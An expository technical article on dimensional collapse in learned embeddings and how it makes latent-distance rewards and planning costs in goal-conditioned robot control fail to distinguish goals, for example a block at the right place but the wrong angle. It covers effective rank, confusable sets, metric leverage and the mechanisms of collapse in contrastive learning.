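# Dimensional collapse in control representations and the loss of goal distinctions

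## Goals as points in a learned space

A person can give a robot a goal by showing it a picture of the result, such as a block at the right place and angle on a table. The robot then has to measure how far the present scene is from the picture. A common method is to pass both images through a neural network, the encoder, which turns each image into a list of numbers called its embedding. The goal and the present scene are then two points in the space of embeddings, and the robot uses the distance between them, called the latent distance, to estimate how much is left to do.

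This scheme can fail through dimensional collapse, in which an embedding may have 192 coordinates but vary along only a few directions, so that some differences between scenes do not change it. If the block's angle is one of those differences, the robot can put the block in the right place at the wrong angle and the latent distance will still be zero. Researchers first described the problem in networks that learn from photographs. In control, the embedding also defines success, so an agent that minimizes latent distance has no incentive to correct an error that the distance leaves out.

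### Latent distance as a reward

Comparing the two images pixel by pixel would be simpler, but pixel distance is a poor guide. A small block that has moved by its own width changes about as many pixels as one that has moved right across the table, and a change of lighting alters nearly every pixel without moving anything. Nair, Pong and colleagues (2018), in *Visual Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Goals*, therefore trained an encoder on images from a robot's random movements and computed the reward from its output. Write z for the embedding of the current image and g for the embedding of the goal image. The reward at each step is

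r = −‖z − g‖,

where ‖·‖ is ordinary Euclidean length. This is a dense reward. It rises with every step that brings z nearer to g, and it peaks at zero when the two coincide. A reinforcement learning algorithm, which adjusts an agent's behaviour by trial and error to collect more reward, can then train the agent to reach whatever goal image it receives. Nobody has to write a new reward for each task, or measure where the block actually is.

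Their encoder was part of a variational autoencoder, which trains the encoder together with a decoder, a second network that reconstructs the image from the embedding. Training also pushes the embeddings towards a Gaussian distribution. Nair and colleagues considered a distance that weights some coordinates more than others, but found that plain Euclidean distance worked better. They also tried an ordinary autoencoder, which has a decoder but doesn't push the embeddings towards a Gaussian. Its embeddings also had to hold enough information to reconstruct the scene, but rewards based on the distance between them often produced no meaningful behaviour. An embedding can therefore contain the necessary information even when distances between embeddings make a poor reward.

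A sparse reward equals 1 if the goal is reached, meaning ‖z − g‖ < ε for some small threshold ε, and 0 otherwise. *Wish You Were Here* (Davchev, Sushkov and colleagues, 2021) used this reward on simulated robot arms, in tasks as difficult as plugging a 3.5 mm audio jack into its socket with two arms. After each attempt, the method relabelled the recorded steps with new goals drawn from successful demonstrations, and gave the reward wherever the recorded embedding lay within ε of the new goal. The simulator supplied a separate reward for the real task at the end of an attempt. This check matters because, as Davchev and colleagues note, an arm within ε of its target configuration may still have failed to insert the plug.

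Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020), in *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, define a reinforcement learner's goal as a goal embedding paired with a function that measures progress towards it. When that function is the distance to the embedding, the same network supplies both the goal and the measure of progress, so there is no independent check on what the network omits.

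### The same distance as a planning cost

An agent can also use latent distance without learning any behaviour in advance. For this it needs a predictor, a network that takes the current embedding and an action and outputs the embedding of the next observation. Encoder and predictor together make up a latent world model, which lets the agent test actions before it moves. Most planners of this type search with the cross-entropy method:

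1. Encode the current image and the goal image.
2. Draw a few hundred random action sequences from a Gaussian distribution.
3. For each sequence, apply the predictor one step after another to obtain the embedding it expects at the end.
4. Score each sequence by the squared distance between that final embedding and the goal's embedding.
5. Keep the sequences with the lowest scores, fit a new Gaussian to them, and go back to step 2.
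6. After a fixed number of rounds, carry out the resulting plan or its first part, take a new image, and plan again.

The planner in *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) draws 300 action sequences per round and keeps the best 30. It runs up to 30 rounds on one task and 10 on the others, so it can score 9,000 sequences for a single plan. Each sequence covers 25 actions, and the agent executes all of them before it plans again. In the planners that *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (2026) examines, the agent executes only the first few actions before planning again.

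This search is not guaranteed to find the best sequence, but a better search would not correct a fault in the objective it minimizes. The cross-entropy method ranks candidates only by latent distance, as *Supervise What Decides Success* (2026) notes in its account of the planner. If two action sequences end in the same predicted embedding, the planner ranks them equally, even if one leaves the block in the wrong orientation.

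### How encoders learn without a decoder

Many recent systems have dropped the decoder, because a network that must reconstruct the whole image may use its capacity on shadows and background when the object that matters occupies only a few pixels. These systems instead train the encoder by comparing embeddings with one another, in one of two broad ways.

Contrastive learners work with related and unrelated observations. Two observations form a positive pair if they are versions of the same image (two different crops, for instance) or neighbouring frames of a video. Other observations serve as negatives. The usual loss, InfoNCE, takes this form for one positive pair:

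−log [ exp(s⁺) / (exp(s⁺) + Σ exp(s⁻)) ].

Here s⁺ is the similarity between the two embeddings of the positive pair, and each s⁻ is the similarity between one of them and a negative. Similarity might be the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, or minus half their squared distance. The loss comes near zero only when the positive pair is far more similar than any of the negatives, so training pulls related embeddings together and pushes unrelated ones apart. An encoder that gave every observation the same embedding would have a high loss, because all similarities would be equal. With 255 negatives, the fraction would be 1/256 and the loss would stay at log 256. Echchahed and Castro (2025), in *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the encoder learns little from easy negatives, that very hard ones can hinder learning, and that good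 results tend to need large batches. Pushing unrelated embeddings apart also doesn't force the embeddings to use every available direction.

Non-contrastive learners keep the attraction but drop the repulsion. Without a further change, training has a trivial solution in which every observation receives the same embedding and all pairs agree perfectly. Echchahed and Castro group the remedies into changes to the architecture and changes to the loss. BYOL changes the architecture by training one network to predict the output of another, whose weights are a slow running average of the first network's. *A Cookbook of Self-Supervised Learning* (Balestriero, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2023) describes SimSiam as a simplification of BYOL that drops the running average and instead blocks the training signal on one of the two sides. VICReg changes the loss by adding anti-collapse regularizers, in this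 case terms that keep the variance of each coordinate high and the correlation between coordinates low.

### LeWorldModel and the test tasks

A joint-embedding world model, or JEPA (joint-embedding predictive architecture), is trained so that the embedding its predictor outputs for the next moment agrees with the embedding its encoder assigns to the frame that actually follows. LeWorldModel (LeWM) is a compact example that several other 2026 papers use as a baseline.

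LeWM's encoder is a small vision transformer with about 5 million weights, which turns an image of 224 by 224 pixels into 192 numbers. The predictor is another transformer, with about 10 million weights. Both learn together from recorded images and actions, with no rewards and no description of any task, by minimizing

‖ẑ − z′‖² + λ · SIGReg(Z),

where z′ is the embedding of the next frame, ẑ is the predictor's estimate of it, and Z is a batch of embeddings. The first term alone would lead the encoder to a constant, because a constant is perfectly predictable. SIGReg, the anti-collapse regularizer, penalizes a batch to the extent that its distribution departs from a Gaussian with equal variance in every direction. The weight λ, normally 0.1, is the only setting in the loss that Maes and colleagues find they need to tune.

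Judging by the overview in *GOLeWM* (2026), related models differ mainly in where the encoder comes from. DINO-WM trains only a predictor, on top of a frozen image encoder called DINOv2. A frozen encoder cannot collapse while the predictor trains, but it also cannot adapt to the task. V-JEPA 2-AC starts from an encoder already trained on video. PLDM, like LeWM, learns the encoder and predictor jointly from pixels, but to prevent collapse it needs a loss with seven terms, several of them adapted from VICReg. On Push-T, Maes and colleagues report a success rate 18% higher for LeWM than for PLDM, and LeWM plans up to 48 times faster than DINO-WM.

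A handful of tasks recur in this research:

- In Push-T, the agent is a dot on a plane that pushes a T-shaped block until its position and angle match a target.
- In OGBench-Cube, a simulated robot arm picks up a cube and places it at a target location.
- In TwoRoom, a dot travels from one room to a target point in another through the only door between them.
- In Reacher, an arm with two joints moves in a plane, and in the version LeWM uses both joints must match a target configuration.
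- In PointMaze, the agent steers a point through a maze to a target position.
- AntMaze sets a similar problem for a simulated four-legged robot, which also has to coordinate its legs in order to walk there.
- DROID is a collection of videos of real robot arms handling everyday objects, and *H-JEPA* (2026) uses clips from it to test a planner.

In the simulated tasks the true state is available, so researchers can compare the latent distance with what really happened. For TwoRoom, OGBench-Cube and Reacher, Maes and colleagues take the start and the goal from the same recorded episode, 25 steps apart, and allow the agent 50 actions. The tasks are therefore short, and the goal is always reachable.

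### Covariance, effective rank and the two kinds of collapse

When a system with a decoder trains badly, the redrawn images look wrong and someone notices. Joint-embedding methods give no such visible warning, as Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues (2022) observe in *RankMe*, and the value of the loss is not much help either. Researchers therefore examine how the embeddings spread out. They encode N observations as vectors z₁ to z_N, each with d coordinates, subtract the mean z̄, and compute the covariance matrix:

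C = (1/N) Σ (zᵢ − z̄)(zᵢ − z̄)ᵀ.

The covariance matrix of d-dimensional embeddings has d rows and d columns. Its diagonal holds the variance of each coordinate, and the other entries record how pairs of coordinates vary together. The matrix has d perpendicular eigenvectors, and the embeddings' components along them are uncorrelated. Each eigenvector's eigenvalue is the variance along it, so an eigenvalue of zero, or almost zero, marks a collapsed direction.

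Jing, Vincent and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Dimensional Collapse in Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning*, distinguish two failures. In complete collapse every observation receives the same embedding, and all the eigenvalues are zero. In dimensional collapse the embeddings still vary, but only within a subspace smaller than the space available, so some eigenvalues vanish and others do not. (The vocabulary is not settled: Echchahed and Castro write "total dimensional collapse" for the constant embedding.)

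Take four scenes, with a block on the left or the right of a table, either straight or turned, and three encoders with two coordinates each:

| Scene | Healthy encoder | Dimensional collapse | Complete collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, straight | (−1, −1) | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) |
| Left, turned | (−1, 1) | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) |
| Right, straight | (1, −1) | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Right, turned | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
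| Eigenvalues of C | 1 and 1 | 2 and 0 | 0 and 0 |

In the middle case, both coordinates have variance 1, so checking them one at a time would reveal nothing wrong. But they always move together, so all the variance lies along the diagonal direction (1, 1) and none along (1, −1). The latent distance between a straight and a turned block on the left is 2 for the healthy encoder and 0 for this one. The eigenvalues, 2 and 0, do not identify which variable the encoder lost, because an encoder that kept the angle and lost the position could have the same pair.

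Real embeddings rarely produce exact zeros, and rounding error alone can turn a zero into a small positive number. Effective rank gets round this by replacing the count of nonzero eigenvalues with a smooth measure. Divide each eigenvalue by the sum of them all to get its share pₖ of the total variance, then compute

exp(−Σ pₖ log pₖ).

The result is d if all directions have equal variance and 1 if a single direction has all of it. The healthy encoder has an effective rank of 2, and the dimensionally collapsed one has an effective rank of 1. Under complete collapse there is no variance to divide, so the shares are undefined. If both coordinates have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.9, the eigenvalues are 1.9 and 0.1, the shares are 0.95 and 0.05, and the effective rank is about 1.22.

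That figure uses the definition in *Sub-JEPA* (2026), which applies the formula to the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix. Garrido and colleagues apply the same formula to the singular values of the embedding matrix. For embeddings with mean zero, these are proportional to the square roots of the eigenvalues. Taking square roots makes the shares more even (about 0.81 and 0.19 here), so the same embeddings score 1.62. Effective ranks from different papers are therefore directly comparable only if the definitions match. Even then, Garrido and colleagues advise using the measure only to compare runs of the same method, because other factors besides rank affect performance.

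Reported effective ranks span almost the whole possible range. In *The Sense Paradigm for World Models* (2026), LeWM and VICReg reach 25 to 32 out of a possible 32, while a model with a target network reaches 1.6 on a pendulum task. On DROID, the *H-JEPA* models trained without SIGReg have effective ranks between 1 and 14 out of a possible 384.

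## When two goals become indistinguishable

If two goals have the same embedding, an agent that learns from latent distance receives the same reward in every state for either goal. Training the agent for one goal therefore also trains it for the other. Effective rank doesn't show which goals share an embedding, so identifying them requires comparing the encoder with the variables that define the task.

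### The null space of a linear encoder

Suppose that n numbers describe a scene completely, such as the position and angle of a block, and collect them in a vector s. The simplest encoder multiplies this vector by a fixed matrix W, so that z = Ws. The embeddings of two states s and s′ then differ by

z − z′ = W(s − s′).

The latent distance between states s and s′ is zero exactly when W maps their difference s − s′ to zero. The vectors that W maps to zero make up its null space, so two states have identical embeddings when their difference lies in that space.

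Each scene in the four-scene example can be written as (position, angle), where position is −1 for left and 1 for right, and angle is −1 for straight and 1 for turned. For the dimensionally collapsed encoder, both rows of W are (1, 0), so both embedding coordinates copy the position. The null space of W contains every vector of the form (0, a), so turning the block never changes the embedding.

A null space can involve a combination of variables. If W has the single row (1, 1), the embedding is the sum of position and angle, so a block at position 0.5 and angle 0 has the same embedding as a block at position 0 and angle 0.5. Changing either variable alone still changes the embedding. A test that varied them one at a time would therefore show that both are represented, but it would not reveal that these two goals are indistinguishable.

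The dimension of the null space is n minus the rank of W. If three independently varying variables describe the scene, an encoder with 192 coordinates and rank 3 has 189 collapsed directions but has lost nothing. At rank 2, it has 190 collapsed directions, and some different states have the same encoding. The number of collapsed directions therefore means little unless we know how many variables the task has.

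A neural network has no single null space because it is nonlinear. Its embedding may depend on the angle in one part of the table but not in another. The network can also give distant states the same embedding while responding to every small change. For example, an encoder that outputs only the sine of an angle gives 0.5 for both 30 and 150 degrees, although a small turn from either angle changes the output. A definition for networks therefore has to compare whole states with the goal.

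### Confusable sets

Let φ be any encoder, g a goal state and ε the success threshold. The confusable set of the goal is

K(g) = { s : ‖φ(s) − φ(g)‖ < ε },

the set of all states whose embeddings lie within the threshold of the goal's embedding. Every goal has such a set, and a small one is harmless, since most tasks allow some tolerance. The trouble comes from states in K(g) that do not satisfy the task.

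In *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State*, Lin, Baweja and Held (2019) give the matching definition for rewards. A false positive is a reward for an observation whose true state is not a successful one, and a false negative is a missing reward in a successful state. To compare the two, they trained a simulated arm to reach a point and flipped some of the rewards at random. The agent learned even at a very high rate of false negatives, but its performance fell sharply as false positives increased. After a false negative, the agent can still find other rewards, whereas a false positive reinforces returning to the wrong place. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024) reports the same asymmetry for rewards based on how similar the agent's behavior is to an instruction.

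A collapsed encoder causes worse errors than random flips in the reward. If an agent visits every state many times, the true goal still has the highest average reward despite random flips. A collapsed encoder rewards the same wrong states every time, so more data does not average out the error.

Lowering the threshold doesn't help either if the embeddings coincide exactly. Lin and colleagues avoid false positives by rewarding the agent only when its observation is identical to the goal observation. This works because they assume each observation corresponds to one true state. The same rule could produce false positives if applied to embeddings, because a state whose angle differs from the goal's can have the same embedding as the goal, and K(g) then contains that state however small ε is.

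### Metric leverage

In the extreme case, two states have identical embeddings. More often, their embeddings differ, but by too little to affect the agent's choices. In *Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models*, Hu, Dubost and colleagues (2026) measure this with metric leverage, the average contribution of one embedding direction to squared latent distance.

The derivation starts from the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix. Subtract the mean from every embedding, and let cₖ be the component of an embedding along eigenvector k. Because the eigenvectors are perpendicular, the squared distance between two embeddings is a plain sum:

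‖z − z′‖² = Σ (cₖ − c′ₖ)².

Now draw the two observations independently from the same data. The metric leverage of direction k is the expected value of its term in the sum, and expanding the square gives

E[(cₖ − c′ₖ)²] = E[cₖ²] + E[c′ₖ²] − 2E[cₖc′ₖ].

Both components have mean zero, so each of the first two terms equals the variance λₖ. The draws are independent, so E[cₖc′ₖ] = E[cₖ]E[c′ₖ] = 0. The metric leverage is therefore 2λₖ.

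Dividing a direction's leverage by the sum over all directions gives λₖ/Σλ, its share of the average squared distance. Effective rank is computed from these shares. Multiplying every embedding by 10 would multiply every leverage by 100 but leave the shares unchanged. A planner would still rank its candidates in the same order, but a fixed success threshold would be much stricter.

Metric leverage is defined for a direction in the embedding, and one state variable may be spread over many directions or share one with other variables. It is also an average over random pairs, whereas a planner compares outcomes that start from the same scene and often end near the same goal. Metric leverage does not indicate whether a decoder could recover a variable. Hu and colleagues prove that a variable can be exactly recoverable even when its leverage is arbitrarily small.

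### A block at the wrong angle

Take a block whose state consists of x, y and angle. Standardize each variable by dividing it by its standard deviation, so that each has variance 1, and suppose that the three are uncorrelated. The encoder multiplies x and y by 1 and the angle by 0.01. A planner then chooses between two outcomes:

| | Error in x | Error in y | Error in angle | Squared latent cost |
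|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome A | 0 | 0 | 2 | (0.01 × 2)² = 0.0004 |
| Outcome B | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0.05² = 0.0025 |

The planner chooses A because its cost is less than a sixth of B's. If the standard deviation is 10 centimetres for x and 40 degrees for the angle, A leaves the block 80 degrees from the goal angle, while B leaves it at the goal angle but 5 millimetres to one side. With a squared threshold of 0.001, A counts as a success and B as a failure. Both classifications are wrong for a task that allows errors of up to a centimetre and ten degrees.

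The metric leverages are 2, 2 and 0.0002, so the angle contributes about one part in 20,000 of the average squared distance. The effective rank is 2.001, and it would be 2 if the encoder had dropped the angle.

This problem is hard to fix by lowering the threshold. At a squared threshold of 0.001, the confusable set extends about 0.03 standard deviations from the goal in x and y, but 3.16 standard deviations (126 degrees) in angle. Rejecting an angle error of 4 degrees would require lowering the squared threshold to 0.000001. The block would then have to be within a tenth of a millimetre of the target, far more precision than the task needs.

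Because 0.01 is still more than zero, if two outcomes have the same x and y, the one with the better angle has the lower cost. A planner with perfect predictions and unlimited search would eventually correct both errors. But real predictors make mistakes, and an error of 0.02 in the predicted embedding is as large as the entire effect of turning the block by 80 degrees. Real planners do misrank outcomes. In one case from *PhyLatent* (2026), the latent ordering led to an outcome 10.00 centimetres from the goal when another candidate would have ended 1.49 centimetres away.

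### Why more reward does not correct the error

The argument that such an encoder can leave an agent in the wrong configuration rests on four premises:

1. The reward depends on the state only through its embedding.
2. Two states differ only along directions that the encoder has collapsed, so their embeddings coincide.
3. One of the two states satisfies the task and the other does not.
4. The agent can reach the wrong state, and stay in it, at no greater cost than the right one.

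The reward therefore gives the agent no reason to choose the right state. Better optimization doesn't change this, because the wrong state is already optimal. Better vision doesn't help either, because an agent can act on the full image, where the angle is clearly visible, and still have no incentive to correct it.

The argument fails if some of the reward doesn't depend on the embedding. The cable-insertion system of Davchev and colleagues adds a reward from the simulator for completing the real task, so two states with the same embedding can still earn different rewards.

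The argument also fails if the lost difference doesn't matter to the task. When the encoder drops only a shadow or the angle of a round puck, the premise that just one of the two states satisfies the task is false, and the loss is harmless or even useful. The same encoder can therefore be adequate for placing a block anywhere on a mark but inadequate for fitting it into a slot. The covariance matrix doesn't distinguish these uses because it contains no information about the task.

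The argument assumes that the wrong state is no harder to reach than the correct one, which is false in some setups. A block between two rails, for example, may only be able to reach the target at the correct angle. The agent then succeeds even with an encoder that doesn't register angle at all, because the rails prevent wrong angles that the reward doesn't penalize. Easy test tasks can have a similar effect. If a block starts at the right angle and the agent only has to push it a short way, the block may keep that angle. Good results on such tasks are therefore weak evidence that the encoder distinguishes angles.

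The words "and stay in it" matter when the encoder loses something that changes over time. Suppose it encodes the block's position but not its speed. A block sliding through the target has the same embedding as one at rest there, but a moment later it has left the target and the reward has dropped. An agent that collects reward over many steps can therefore learn to stop the block. If the encoder loses the block's angle instead, the agent cannot learn to correct it, because a block at rest keeps its angle and the reward never changes.

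### Drift and attraction

When the reward is flat between the correct and incorrect states, the agent may drift, so that the final angle depends on where the block started, random actions during training, or the network's initialization. Drift will sometimes produce the correct angle by chance. Some algorithms also add a small bonus for varied actions, and nothing counteracts that bonus where the reward is flat.

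Attraction is a stronger effect, and it occurs when the wrong state is easier to reach. Suppose the reward depends only on a block's position, and turning the block usually moves it off target temporarily. If a turn takes five steps and displaces the block by 0.2 at each, the agent loses a total of 1 in reward and gains nothing afterwards. An agent that maximizes reward will therefore learn to leave the block crooked, because the encoder has lost the block's orientation and correcting it only lowers the reward.

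Experiments should be able to distinguish drift from attraction, though not by success rate alone. Under drift, the final angles should be scattered or close to their starting values, and they should differ between training runs. Under attraction, the same easy configuration should recur across runs and become more common with longer training. Making that configuration harder to reach should also change the agent's choice.

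### Do goal representations matter at all?

*Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?* (Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) raises a serious objection to all this, suggesting that the geometry of goal embeddings has little effect on success. The experiments used recorded data from maze tasks, including antmaze-large, which puts AntMaze's four-legged robot in a large maze.

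Sakib and colleagues used a maze with a known map, so they could compute the shortest path between any two cells exactly. They described each goal by its distances from 256 landmark locations, then replaced those distances with 256 random numbers, drawn once for each cell and kept fixed. The random code identifies the goal cell but contains no geometry, and its rank correlation with the true distances was 0.004. With one learning algorithm, GCIVL, the agent succeeded in 31.9% of attempts with random codes, 30.0% with exact distances and 32.2% with learned codes. These differences are well within the variation between training runs.

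Partial damage to the distances had little effect either. In one test, noise partly reversed the ranking of distant goals, and success fell by 6.4 points with GCIVL and 5.1 with a second algorithm. Neither drop is statistically distinguishable from zero. By contrast, attaching a random code to the robot's position instead of the goal made a difference of 39.6 points. The main limit on success seems to have been how the network received the robot's location.

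This is good evidence that an agent can manage without meaningful distances between goal codes, but not that it can manage when goals share a code. Each cell had its own random code, so the policy, the rule that turns the agent's inputs into actions, could learn what to do for each goal. The code was an input to the learner, and distances between codes never entered the reward. The reward came from the maze itself, at 0 for reaching the true goal and −1 for every other step. A policy that confused two goals would therefore have lost reward, which would have given training a signal to correct it.

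The same random codes would make a very poor reward. Each of the 256 coordinates has variance 1, and therefore a metric leverage of 2, so the average squared distance between two cells is 512. Almost every cell would be about 22.6 from the goal, whether it was right next to it or at the far end of the maze. The robot could not use these distances to judge whether it was getting closer, even though the codes have nearly full effective rank and keep all the cells apart.

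The result has limits even for codes used as inputs. Sakib and colleagues tested navigation from coordinates, not images. Geometry can also evidently help if the network can use it. When they let the policy and value networks read the goal code through an attention mechanism, success on antmaze-large rose from 30.0% to 63.2% with exact distances, but only from 32.2% to 36.1% with learned codes.

Giving two goals the same code does much more damage than scrambling the geometry of the codes. *Action-Sufficient Goal Representations* (Hyeon, Park and colleagues, 2026) shows this with an agent on the integer line that can step left or right. Suppose the agent receives only its distance from the goal, |s − g|. A goal one step to the right and a goal one step to the left both give a distance of 1, but they require opposite actions. The agent can calculate from the distance how many steps it needs,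 but not which direction to go, so its policy cannot be optimal for both goals even if its reward is correct.

They turn the example into a general condition. A goal representation Z is action-sufficient if

I(A; G | S, Z) = 0,

where A is the optimal action, G the goal and S the current state. The expression on the left is the information that the goal would still provide about the right action after the agent knows S and Z. If it is positive, no amount of data or training allows the policy to match the optimal one. On the integer line, with the two goals equally likely, the missing information is one bit, and the agent can do no better than guess.

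Hyeon and colleagues found signs of the same problem in the OGBench cube tasks. They gave each policy intermediate goals from an ideal path, so poor high-level planning could not explain a failure. Policies that learned their goal representation by predicting value, roughly the time left to reach the goal, still succeeded much less often than those that learned it by predicting actions. The value predictions were reliable, rising correctly along most of the path.

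Collapse can therefore do harm in two ways. If the goal embedding is an input, the policy may lack the information it needs to act, even under a perfect reward. If latent distance is the reward, the policy may have that information but no incentive to use it. The random-code experiment prevents both problems by giving every cell a distinct code and rewarding true success.

### Evidence from trained policies

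Most of the direct evidence for the second route comes from planners. There seems to be no well-documented case in which researchers trained a policy on embedding distance, saw it settle in a wrong configuration, and traced the error to a collapsed direction they had measured, although several experiments come close.

The closest is LEXA, an agent that Mendonca, Rybkin and colleagues (2021) describe in *Discovering and Achieving Goals via World Models*. LEXA learns a world model from images and then trains a policy inside it to reach goal images. One version rewards the policy for the cosine similarity between the current latent state and the goal's. Another rewards it for reducing an estimate of the number of steps left. The success rates, in percent, depended heavily on the task:

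| Task | Cosine similarity | Estimated steps |
|---|---|---|
| Kitchen, with objects such as a kettle and a cabinet | 6.02 | 37.50 |
| RoboBins, with two blocks and two bins | 45.83 | 69.44 |
| Quadruped, body poses only | 56.11 | 31.39 |
| Walker, body poses only | 73.06 | 36.72 |

Mendonca and colleagues attribute the poor results with objects to how easily the robot can move its own body. Matching the arm to the goal image quickly raises similarity by a large amount, so the policy focuses on the arm and neglects the objects. This explanation fits attraction better than drift. Cosine similarity is the better reward when only the robot's body matters.

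It is less clear that LEXA's latent states had lost the objects. The world model also learned to reconstruct its images, which favors retaining information about the objects, and the main results include no measure of rank. The latent states may have represented the objects, but with too little effect on the similarity. The objects may also have been harder to learn to move, although the improvement from using estimated steps as the reward shows that the choice of reward made a large difference.

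Lin and colleagues claim more directly that agents exploit embedding rewards, by reaching high-reward states without achieving the goal. They trained policies on rewards from an autoencoder, a variational autoencoder and a network designed for planning. In a task of pushing a rope into shape, none of these policies reached reasonable accuracy, while a policy with access to the true state and one trained with their exact-match reward both did. They attribute the failures to exploitation, but the published curves show only the final distance from the goal, from two training runs. The curves don't show that the failed policies were collecting high rewards, and a policy that had failed to learn would also end far from the goal.

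*Few-Shot Goal Inference for Visuomotor Learning and Planning* (2018) reports that in most of the rope tasks where the agent did badly, reinforcement learning had still succeeded in optimizing the learned objective, as would be expected if the agent were exploiting flaws in that objective. However, the reward came from a classifier trained to recognize success, not from the distance between two embeddings. The same experiments also tested autoencoder distance, which had a median error of 0.59, compared with 0.54 for pixel distance and 0.27 for the classifier.

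A policy can also temporarily pursue states that falsely resemble its goal. In single-goal contrastive reinforcement learning, the agent receives no external reward and learns embeddings from its own experience. Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025) prove in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* that, if training aligns the embeddings of states with those of their likely futures, the agent in effect maximizes the similarity between the states it visits and the goal. It should therefore head for regions that resemble the goal even when they are far from it, and the paper's experiments confirm this.

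The attraction fades because the encoder keeps learning. As the agent explores a region without finding the goal, contrastive training lowers the similarity between that region and the goal. Bastankhah and colleagues prove that in an idealized version of the algorithm, the similarity falls to zero, after which the region no longer attracts the agent. This correction cannot happen if the encoder is frozen, and it happens during continued training only if the loss pushes the wrong state away from the goal.

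## Why contrastive learners lose dimensions

A contrastive loss pushes the embeddings of unrelated observations apart, but it can still leave some of the available directions unused. Jing and colleagues showed this in 2021 by training SimCLR, a contrastive learner for images, for 100 passes through ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs. They then computed the covariance matrix of the 128-coordinate vectors that SimCLR's loss compares, using photographs outside the training set. Some of its eigenvalues had dropped to zero, which means the vectors did not vary in the corresponding directions.

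Embeddings can be far apart without using every dimension of their space. Suppose an encoder with a 128-dimensional output places 256 observations on a single line, 10 units apart, and gives both members of each positive pair the same embedding. If similarity is minus half the squared distance, each positive pair has a similarity of 0 and its nearest negatives have a similarity of −50. Since exp(−50) is about 2 × 10⁻²², the InfoNCE loss is practically zero, even though the embeddings don't vary in 127 of the 128 directions.

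SimCLR scales every vector to length 1, so it cannot place 256 points far apart along a line. Some directions still collapsed, which Jing and colleagues trace to two mechanisms, one in the data and one in the layers of the network. They derive both for linear networks.

### Strong variation within positive pairs

The simplest case is a linear encoder, z = Wx, where x is the input. Take an observation xᵢ, its positive partner xᵢ′, and the other observations xⱼ in the batch, which serve as negatives. With minus half the squared distance as the similarity, the InfoNCE loss for xᵢ is

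Lᵢ = ½‖W(xᵢ − xᵢ′)‖² + log [ exp(−½‖W(xᵢ − xᵢ′)‖²) + Σⱼ exp(−½‖W(xᵢ − xⱼ)‖²) ].

For any vector d, the gradient of ½‖Wd‖² with respect to W is Wddᵀ. Let αᵢⱼ be the share of the bracketed sum that comes from negative j, and αᵢᵢ the share that comes from the positive. Gradient descent with very small steps then changes W at the rate

dW/dt = WX,

X = Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢⱼ (xᵢ − xⱼ)(xᵢ − xⱼ)ᵀ − Σᵢ (1 − αᵢᵢ)(xᵢ − xᵢ′)(xᵢ − xᵢ′)ᵀ,

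where j runs over the negatives. The first term is a weighted covariance of the data, built from differences between unrelated observations. The second is a weighted covariance of the differences within positive pairs. Because the shares for each observation add up to 1, its negatives together have a weight of 1 − αᵢᵢ, exactly the weight of its positive pair. X therefore compares how much unrelated observations differ along each input direction with how much related ones do.

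Suppose the data variance along one direction is 1 and the pair variance is 2. If X stays fixed and this direction is one of its eigenvectors, the encoder's response to it changes at a rate of 1 − 2 = −1 times its current size, so it shrinks as exp(−t). With a pair variance of 0.5, the rate is +0.5 and the response grows as exp(0.5t). By t = 5, the shrinking response is 0.7% of its initial size and the growing one is about 12 times its initial size.

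Jing and colleagues proved the general result that if X is fixed and has a negative eigenvalue, some singular values of W vanish, so the covariance matrix of the embeddings loses rank. They tested this on a linear encoder with 16 inputs and 16 outputs. The data varied equally in all 16 directions, and the two members of a pair differed by random noise in only 8 of them. When the noise was strong enough, some singular values of W vanished.

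SimCLR makes its positive pairs by altering photographs with random crops, flips, blurring, colour shifts and greyscale conversion. If these alterations change a photograph's colours more than colours typically differ between photographs, training shrinks the encoder's response to colour. This may help with recognizing a dog, but it would be a serious loss for an agent whose goal is to put the red block in the red bin.

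### Why large directions outgrow small ones

Collapse also occurs when the differences within positive pairs are small and every eigenvalue of X is positive. A single linear layer would then keep all its directions, but a network with two layers may not. Write z = W₂W₁x. By the chain rule, the layers change at the rates

dW₁/dt = W₂ᵀW₂W₁X and dW₂/dt = W₂W₁XW₁ᵀ.

These rates imply that W₁W₁ᵀ − W₂ᵀW₂ never changes. Jing and colleagues show that both matrices keep growing, so this difference becomes negligible in comparison. W₁W₁ᵀ and W₂ᵀW₂ therefore end up with the same eigenvectors. (The proof assumes distinct singular values.) The layers are then aligned, meaning that each output direction of the first layer feeds exactly one input direction of the second.

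Once the layers are aligned, each such channel develops separately. The first layer multiplies the signal along an input direction v by a singular value σ₁, and the second multiplies the result by σ₂. Substituting this into the matrix equations gives

dσ₁/dt = c σ₁σ₂² and dσ₂/dt = c σ₂σ₁², with c = vᵀXv.

If the two layers start with equal values, they stay equal, and both equations become dσ/dt = cσ³. The solution is

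σ(t) = σ(0) / √(1 − 2cσ(0)²t).

The cube gives a large advantage to whichever channel starts out larger. Take two channels with the same growth constant, c = 0.5, but with starting values of 1 and 0.1. A single layer would multiply both by the same factor. With two layers, they develop very differently:

| At t = 0.99 | Larger channel | Smaller channel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting value | 1 | 0.1 | 10 |
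| One layer | 1.64 | 0.164 | 10 |
| Each of two layers | 10 | 0.1005 | 99.5 |

The embedding depends on the product of the two layers, which is now 100 for the larger channel and about 0.01 for the smaller. If both inputs have the same variance, the smaller channel's share of the average squared latent distance has fallen from one part in 10,000 to about one part in 98 million.

In this second mechanism, the smaller channel never shrinks. Its information stays in the embedding but hardly affects distances. By contrast, training removes a direction when the variation within positive pairs exceeds the variation in the data. An eigenvalue close to zero isn't enough to tell which of the two has happened.

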